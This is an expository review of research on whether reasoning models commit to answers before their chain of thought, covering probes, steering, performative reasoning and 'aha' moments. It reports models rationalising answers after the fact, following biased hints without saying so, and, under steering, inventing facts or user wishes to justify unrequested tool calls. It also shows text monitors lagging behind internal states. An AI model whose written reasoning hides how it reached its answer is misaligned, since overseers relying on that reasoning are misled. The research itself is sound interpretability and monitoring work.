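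Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two "yes" cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two "no" cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the "yes" case scores higher in three of the four yes-no pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

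A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether it does. While the model runs, researchers add the direction *w* to its activations *h*,

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*,

where *α* sets the strength, and then check whether the answer changes.

### Reading a yes or a no in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso combined both methods in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning.

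Their probe is simple. They averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = mean(yes) − mean(no).

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations point in the direction *w*. The two options were in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

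The table compares the AUC with the CoT gain, which is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one. Each range covers the five models.

| Task | Example | AUC | CoT gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1 to +3 |
| Anachronisms | Is it an anachronism for someone at Iwo Jima to speak into an iPhone? | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10 to +12 |
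| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 |
| Logical deduction | Given clues about the order of three books, is "The black book is the leftmost" plausible? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 |

The probes evidently tracked the model's own answer and not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would presumably have done much worse.

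Cox and colleagues note that the answer is generally harder to predict on tasks where reasoning helps more, which suggests that the models work out those answers as they write. The pattern is loose, though. Reasoning helped by an average of 9 points on sports and 10 on logical deduction, but the sports answers were much easier to predict. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the most predictable answers.

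Sometimes a probe can't predict the answer before the model reasons. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The model got 98.7% right after reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified the model's answer only 17.8% of the time, no better than chance. Larger probes memorised the training examples but did no better on new ones. On MMLU, a probe on the prompt identified the answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

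Han and colleagues checked the MMLU probe by adding an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal 88% of the time, even at a tenth of full strength. The model's real answer could still be present in a form that this probe can't detect, so the probe's failure to find an answer doesn't prove that the model had none.

### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

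Cox and colleagues then steered their five models on questions they had answered correctly, pushing each yes-or-no answer towards its opposite. For comparison, they steered with random directions of the same length at right angles to *w*. A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model until it is more or less guessing, and guessing changes about half of the answers. With random directions, the share of changed answers did level off at around 50%. The probe direction changed answers more often in every combination of model and task, most clearly in the two largest models.

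Steering also changed the reasoning. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model originally stated a true fact and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and changed its answer to match. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, in which the model makes up a false premise and the wrong answer follows from it.

In a pattern called non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For example, one model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, but then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

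In a sample of 200 responses that Cox and colleagues used to check their automatic judge, the judge labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. This combination became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from damaged reasoning. The random directions are better evidence than these labels that the probe direction has a specific effect.

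It is less clear how steering changes the answer. Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment, where the reasoning doesn't support the changed answer, is evidence against an effect through the text. That is reasonable for those cases. In the confabulation cases, however, steering may have produced the false premise, which may then have guided the answer. For example, writing that Messi plays basketball could lead the model to judge a basketball sentence plausible.

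The results differed for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were considerably harder to predict before it started to reason, except on the anachronisms task, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed its answers hardly more than steering in random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their reasoning text because reinforcement learning has trained them to make that text useful.

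*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) provides some support for this idea. Its probes, which predicted from the prompt whether GPT-OSS would succeed, became less accurate when the model used a higher reasoning setting. But they predicted success rather than which answer the model would give. The steering result also has another possible explanation. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of its network for different tokens, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. Steering can affect the model in some settings, as Kang and colleagues showed when they made it follow altered digits more often by subtracting a direction. Still, results from one reasoning model aren't enough to show how reasoning models behave in general.

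### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

The answers in those experiments came from the models' own response to the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used biased hints instead. They tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They ran the paired-prompt test with a hint towards each option in turn, and labelled the responses to the hinted prompts:

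- *motivated*: the model switches to the hinted option
- *resistant*: the model keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint
- *aligned*: the model chooses the hinted option with or without the hint

The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, or an answer the model appeared to have given earlier in the conversation. Models followed hints more often on CommonsenseQA than on algebra. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata" to test the probes on text that didn't openly mention the hint.

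When a model chooses the hinted option, a reader can't easily tell whether the answer is motivated or aligned. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked GPT-5-nano, a small language model, to make this distinction from the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. A probe using only the activations from before the reasoning did about as well. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. A more capable model than GPT-5-nano might narrow the gap.

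The early probe is useful for monitoring because it can flag a response before the model writes it. It is weaker evidence that the model has already chosen the hinted option. Motivated and aligned responses differ only in what the model would have answered without the hint, so a probe can separate them by detecting a conflict between the hint and the answer the model leans toward on its own. For example, if the hint is "mall" on the revolving-door question and the activations also contain an association with banks, the probe could detect that conflict even if the model hasn't settled on either answer.

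Predicting whether a response will be motivated is harder. When the probes had to distinguish motivated responses in advance from all others, including resistant ones, their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. This is well above chance, but in many cases either the early activations didn't determine the outcome or the probes couldn't extract it from them.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, probe accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% partway through, and returned to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model comes back to the hint as it approaches its answer.

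Probe accuracy could dip without the model losing the hint, which stays available in the prompt. Each probe reads the activations at a single token, and these may mostly concern the sentence the model is writing. The probes could identify the hinted option even when the model rejected it, so their high accuracy at the end doesn't show that the hint determined the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the information their probes use has any causal role.

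### Deciding whether to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether reasoning models acting as agents choose to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, each tested on two sets of requests. A simple probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three of them.

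The AUC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning but was nearly perfect by the end. The decision the probe predicted at the start matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model either changed its decision or hadn't yet formed a preference the probe could detect.

For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues used the average difference between the activations before a tool call and those before a reply without one. They tried to prevent calls that the model would normally make and to cause calls that it wouldn't. Their abstract gives the share of decisions that changed as 7% to 79%. At the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, the results were:

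| Model | Requests | Calls prevented | Calls caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, changed no decisions, so the effect seems specific to tool calls.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it still noted that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then decided that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language models sorted the steered responses by how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 cases where steering had caused Qwen to call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, Qwen had invented facts, default values or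 user wishes to justify the call.

When steering prevented a tool call, the model more often produced long, hesitant reasoning. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally called a search tool at once. After steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the city name needed a state after it, and finally asked the user for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they deliberate, and that when steering changes the choice, the reasoning often rationalises the new one. The probe results support the first claim if "encode" means that the choice can be predicted from the activations. The second claim is harder to judge because the steering continued while the model wrote. Steering may have changed the decision first, with the reasons written afterwards to justify it, or it may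 have made those reasons more likely, and they then led to the decision.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first, which suggests that some of the effect went through the reasoning. On When2Call, steering caused a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it. If steering had only replaced a finished decision, a chain of thought would have no obvious reason to double the effect. However, steering acts on every token, so a longer response also gives it more chances to work.

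### The car wash 100 metres away

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studies a mistake that needs no hint or steering. In the test question, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 responses, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. It was wrong in at least 85% of sampled responses under every system prompt, even with its reasoning mode on. One response raised the possibility that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't pursue it.

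To look for an early commitment to an answer, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The oracle needed no task-specific training, but its accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Given activations that included the recommendation itself, it identified the answer in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 when Jo asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive".

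Just before the model first recommended an option, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68%). On unrelated prompts, about topics like philosophy and cooking, it output "walk" 17% of the time. It also output "walk" in five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo interprets this as a default towards walking that long reasoning occasionally overrides late in the process.

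This is possible, but the oracle didn't distinguish the responses that ended in "walk" from those that ended in "drive", so it wasn't predicting the answer. It may have detected that the question concerns a short distance, which suggests walking. The measurements also don't fully support the title, because the 68% comes from just before the recommendation, after any deliberation. At the start of the response, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 responses that ended in "walk". With so few cases, the difference from 17% could easily be chance. Jo calls the activation results preliminary.

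### Can the reasoning still overturn an early answer?

A probe can predict a model's answer perfectly even if the model favours that answer only slightly before it reasons. The AUC depends on how the probe ranks different questions, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model favours its answer to any one of them. If nothing in the reasoning counts against a slight initial preference, the model may give the answer it first favoured every time.

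Cox and colleagues tested whether changing the reasoning could overturn answers that probes had predicted in advance. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Depending on the model, this changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% on social judgement. The probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly on both tasks, so their accuracy was a poor guide to how easily reasoning could overturn an answer. When Cox and colleagues instead replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 14% of answers on anachronisms changed. The models didn't need their reasoning to reach these answers, but often abandoned them when the edited reasoning implied the opposite. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed in advance but "held defeasibly", meaning open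 to revision.

A model's own reasoning can also overturn a correct early answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave 100 addition problems to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of its training. Without reasoning, they got 99% and 98% right. On ten problems that both could solve without reasoning, the earlier version had written reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton fed this reasoning back in, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the later version seven times. The text may have contained most or all of the wrong total, so the models may have copied some of these answers, but they still got problems wrong that they could solve without reasoning.

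*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning and found that models often repeated the same error, especially on MuSR. This is consistent with models committing to an answer early, but a model that misunderstands a question may also make the same mistake twice without such a commitment.

### Telling a prediction from a commitment

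A probe may predict the answer only by detecting something in the question. For example, a request to play a song when the only tool controls the volume already points to a reply without a tool call. Probes should therefore first be compared with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) made this comparison for models that decide whether to act or abstain. The text classifier had an AUC of 0.63. Probes did about equally well through the first three quarters of the reasoning, at 0.64 to 0.68, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

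A probe during the reasoning may also detect the option the model is about to mention. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, probes identified that candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. This pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to detect than the next option. Probes at the end of the prompt largely avoid this problem, because the model isn't about to name an option there.

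Steering experiments also need a tighter design. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. took their steering directions from activations before the reasoning but applied them throughout the response. Cox et al. acknowledge that this includes the tokens where the model states its answer, so steering may partly have pushed the model towards a particular word. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows that this concern is realistic, because at the last layer, just raising the output score of a tool's name switched the model's choice at least as well as steering did.

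A better test would steer the model only at the end of the prompt. Researchers could then swap the reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints, by giving the unsteered model the reasoning written after steering and the steered model the original reasoning.

In the Messi example, the unsteered model might also change its answer after reading that Messi plays basketball. The false premise would then have guided the answer, even though steering produced that premise. If the steered model changed its answer with the original, accurate reasoning in place, the early activations would have determined the answer regardless of the text. This second result would be much stronger evidence of post-hoc rationalisation.

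Such a test could also find no effect, because steering doesn't always control information that a probe can read. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) did confine steering to the prompt. Probes could read how difficult a problem was, but pushing the activations along that direction didn't change the length of the model's reasoning. Dalton could read the carried digits in addition problems, but steering along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering late in the reasoning produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering along a random direction. These failures don't prove that the models don't use the information, because the models may store it in a more complicated form than a single direction.

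Dalton recommends comparing probe results with how strongly the model favours the answer when asked, and whether that preference lasts. An answer that a probe can read at the start, and that the model strongly favours and keeps through reasoning that could have changed it, would be a much better candidate for a commitment than one that a probe can only predict. Testing for stability requires following the answer through the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes probes that detect the point where a reasoning model settles on its answer.

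## When DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models settle on an answer

A probe at the end of the prompt captures only one moment, and a model may change its answer several times after that. Boppana and colleagues (ICML 2026) followed the answer through whole chains of thought. They studied GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 (the updated R1-0528 version), so their main results are about R1 itself and not a distilled model.

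### Three ways to track the answer

The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. All had four options. At many points in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An *attention probe* reads the activations for all the text so far. It learns how much weight to give each token and outputs a probability for each option.
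- A forced answer at the same point shows which option the model would pick.
- A *monitor*, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the question and the reasoning so far. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour an option.

The probe had to read many tokens to predict the answer well. On R1's MMLU-Redux responses, it predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. An ordinary probe that read a single token was right only 32% of the time, not far above chance. R1 evidently doesn't represent its answer in an easily readable form at every token.

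### How far the text lags behind the answer

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. A reader can't tell from such text that the model is already confident, and the text probably does little to steer the answer.

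They measure the effect with a *performativity rate*. They divide the response into 20 equal parts, work out how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rises in each part, and average the differences:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a response, and the monitor's from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is the difference, 0.60. If both rise equally fast, the rate is 0, which Boppana and colleagues interpret as genuine reasoning. They also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

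| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so R1's 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of its reasoning was performative. Even a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. R1 therefore seems to have had some leaning before it reasoned on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, despite its very low rate there. At the start of those responses, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time, so at least one was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

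The monitor is also at a disadvantage early on. The probe and the forced answer always pick an option, so they should be right about a quarter of the time by chance, whereas the monitor's instructions encourage it to abstain. If an "N/A" counts as a miss, this difference accounts for some of the gap on MMLU-Redux. It is unlikely to account for most of the gap, since the same monitor produced a rate near 0 for R1 on GPQA-Diamond.

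A more useful figure for the question of post-hoc rationalisation is the share of responses in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, that share was 41% for R1 (215 of 522 responses) and 24% for GPT-OSS-120B (124 of 514). For example, when R1 was asked about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probability did not change.

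These responses are the best candidates for post-hoc rationalisation in R1, but the model can still change its answer after the probe reaches high confidence. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 turned to the differences between the two versions, and the text and the probe both moved to a different answer. A researcher who had seen only the earlier steps would have concluded that R1 had settled on an answer.

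Boppana and colleagues suggest that models write performative text because of how developers train them. Rewarding right answers indirectly encourages relevant and mostly true reasoning, which helps the model reach those answers. But it doesn't specifically encourage the model to be brief or to mention that it is already confident.

### Stopping early, and R1's distilled versions

If a model has settled on its answer, stopping it there should save computation without making it less accurate. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Their abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The main text gives 68% and 50%, each at 97% of the original accuracy. These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the savings depend on the threshold,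 which was 95% confidence for MMLU-Redux and 80% for GPQA-Diamond.

The researchers also trained probes on four distilled versions of R1, using only MMLU-Redux. Averaged over the whole response, the best probe for R1 predicted the final answer 88% of the time. For the distilled models, the figure was 55% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion. For the smallest model, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half of the reasoning. For the other three, it stayed roughly level and then rose late. For R1, it was high almost from the start.

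The late rise supports the Sheffield study, in which distilled models' confidence often jumped near the end. That jump might have come from faulty forced answers, but these probes don't rely on them. The distilled models seem to settle later than R1 on the same questions.

Boppana and colleagues attribute this to size, since a larger model stores more knowledge in its weights and needs less reasoning to find an answer. But R1 was also trained differently from its distilled versions, and the three middle sizes behaved much alike. Most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, possibly because their training was unstable, so small differences between sizes are hard to trust.

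### The commitment boundary

The monitor in those experiments shows when a reader could predict the model's answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026) instead looks for the sentence at which the answer becomes stable. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, but not DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond.

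They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability *p*ᵢ of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. The effect of sentence *i* is

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁,

and the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. If the probability runs 5%, 8%, 10%, 92%, 93%, the boundary is the sentence that raised it from 10% to 92%. This differs slightly from a commitment point, after which the answer no longer changes. In practice the two nearly coincide here, because after the boundary the probability never fell back below the midpoint between its values without reasoning and with all of it.

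For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest step in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The size of this step is more informative than the presence of a boundary in every chain, because any rising series has a largest step. Confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level.

Before the boundary, the model often became confident in one answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later switched to another. Chains of thought with at least one such temporary answer averaged 688 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B solved the same problem several times, it mostly considered the same temporary answers, which would be unlikely if they were random filler.

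How early the answer stabilised depended mainly on the model. Gemma's answer stabilised after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the question set, and GPT-OSS-20B's after 43% to 68%. The researchers call the reasoning after that point *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

To check this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction and then forced an answer.

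| Share of numbers altered | Answers that survive changes before the boundary | Answers that survive changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers altered the later text, they left the earlier text in place, so the model still had a complete and correct derivation. When they altered the earlier text, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no other text to rely on. Corruption tests also can't easily distinguish between a model using an argument and copying a stated result. When the researchers altered half of the numbers in the later text, 28% of answers still changed. The later text may rarely affect the answer in normal use, but it can when it contains errors.

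Stopping the reasoning once a probe detected a settled answer gave similar results. On GPQA-Diamond, this cut GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning tokens by 35% with a small loss of accuracy. On ZebraLogic, it cut them by only 6%, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss probably comes from stopping before the answer had settled, which the probe did in up to 20% of chains on question sets it wasn't trained on.

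The researchers excluded every chain of thought where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. This makes sense for a study of how reasoning changes answers, but it removes the clearest candidates for post-hoc rationalisation, where the model had its answer before reasoning. The study can therefore show how much text follows the moment of commitment when reasoning has helped, but not how often a model starts with its answer already settled. The filter would exclude most of the 41% of R1's MMLU-Redux responses that had high confidence throughout.

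### Does difficulty or model family matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that model family has a stronger effect. Much of the disagreement comes from which questions each study kept. Boppana and colleagues found that R1's performativity rate was 0.417 on a set of recall questions and 0.012 on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* removed questions that the model could answer immediately. This left only hard questions, so difficulty varied less and could have less effect on the results.

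The two measures are also affected by different behaviors. The boundary's position is a fraction of the total length, so a model that rechecks its work three times will have an early boundary even if it took as long as any other model to find its answer. Gemma's 13% to 23% could reflect quick decisions, long rechecking or both.

Boppana and colleagues' figures are consistent with both question difficulty and the choice of model having an effect. R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same rate on MMLU-Redux. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, R1's rate was 0.012 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 0.227, so the model made a large difference on hard questions. The forced answers show the same difference, so it isn't just due to a poor probe for GPT-OSS-120B. Plausibly, difficulty largely determines whether a model has an answer before it starts, and training affects how long it continues after finding one.

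In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that how closely a model's written reasoning matches its internal answer depends more on the questions than on the model. They tested nine models, including three of R1's distilled versions, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% inside the model, and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Average agreement did not differ significantly among four models from different families, but it varied widely between sets of problems. For example, agreement for Qwen2.5-32B was 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 4% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

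Despite similar averages, agreement on MMLU-Pro alone ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 27B to 92% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own. A model that never finds the correct answer, internally or in its text, would score perfect agreement, so a high score may sometimes reflect failure to solve the problem more than openness.

Their detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches between the two checks, 58% of them from steps where the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this pattern left accuracy essentially unchanged.

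Sometimes the model settles only shortly before it answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. It had to write a few lines before giving its verdict. They compared the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts at each token,

*δ* = *S*(yes) − *S*(no),

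and counted the model as committed once *δ* favoured its eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, and never switched back. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, on average, in responses where the verdict came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The model also committed in advance to verdicts that were wrong, so the signal shows what it is going to say and not whether that is right.

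### "Wait" and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write "wait" and seem to think again, or announce a sudden realisation, which researchers call an "aha" moment. These passages may not reflect any real insight, though they look like the best evidence in the text that a model is still deciding. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore counts a change of strategy as an "aha" moment only if earlier versions of the model kept failing the problem and seldom changed strategy partway, and if responses with the change are right more often than responses overall.

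The timing of the phrase also matters. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" that comes before the jump in the answer's probability tends to introduce an alternative, as in "Wait, but in this case", while one that comes after the jump tends to introduce a check of something the model has already worked out, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

Boppana and colleagues present the main evidence that a model's backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations are genuine. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of these moments, with instructions to flag only real changes of course. R1's responses contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps when the probe was highly confident throughout, and 4.5 otherwise. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

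This supports a link between these moments and uncertainty, but a weaker one than the abstract describes. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. A rate about twice as high isn't close to exclusive, and the comparison group contains every response that wasn't confident throughout, including those without a large shift. Difficulty may also explain the pattern, because a hard question could make a model both less confident and more likely to reconsider, even if reconsidering has no effect.

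Boppana and colleagues ran a closer test, checking whether the text changes course at about the same time as the probe's prediction. They looked for sudden changes of 20% in the probability of the leading option, then checked the next ten steps for reconsideration. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as otherwise, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. They found no such pattern for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the results for GPT-OSS-120B were inconsistent, and different window lengths and thresholds changed the trends substantially. The evidence therefore links reconsideration in the text to uncertain responses, but not reliably to the moment when the model switches answers internally.

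*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also reports a simpler count of sentences that open with words like "wait", "but" or "check". These were about as common after the boundary as before it, even though the answer's probability barely changed after it. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, because Gemini's labels were meant to cover only real changes of course, while the word count includes every "Wait, let me verify" that ends in the same answer. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wait" alone whether the answer might still change.

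After a model has written down an answer, rechecking rarely changes it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. A language model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. In more than 90% of cases, the next answer matched the previous one or was also correct, and usually fewer than 2% of rechecks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also rechecked more on easier problems.

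The 2% figure makes rechecking look worse than it is, since many first answers were already correct. Text that repeats and checks answers may also be useful for training. When Kang, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on reasoning with six successive answers instead of one, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers rather than better corrections.

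Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure the effect of each step directly. They altered the numbers in a step slightly, forced an answer straight after it, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two changes:

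score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

For instance, altering a check might lower the answer's probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 40% to 10% when they contain errors. The score would be ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The second term raises the score of a step that repeats earlier work but could rescue the answer if that work were wrong.

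Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron 3 Super's. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, a model had found that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and calculated the same value to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

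Some steps may also score low because Zhao and colleagues force the answer straight after each step. A step that defines a quantity needed much later can then look useless, because the model can't answer yet, whether or not the step is correct. They acknowledge that the score may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. But Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Many of the low-scoring steps were therefore unnecessary, at least while the others remained.

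A model can have a correct check in its text and not use it. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues took cases where the earlier steps contained planted errors, the check was right, and the model still gave a wrong answer. They then steered the model's activations on the words of the check, using the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, steering led the model to answer about 51% of these cases correctly, so the information in the check was usable.

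These results fit a model that has settled on an answer and whose further reasoning has no effect on it, though that reasoning might still correct an error. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, using R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. At 90 points where the model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier" that gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced an immediate answer, the model was right only 32% of the time and mostly repeated the wrong answer. When they let it continue, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

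In that experiment, the later reasoning protected the answer, though similar text would have seemed pointless if the answer had not been disturbed. The result is also a reason for caution about the commitment boundary, which depends on forced answers, because a forced answer can change completely while the answer the model would eventually give stays almost the same.

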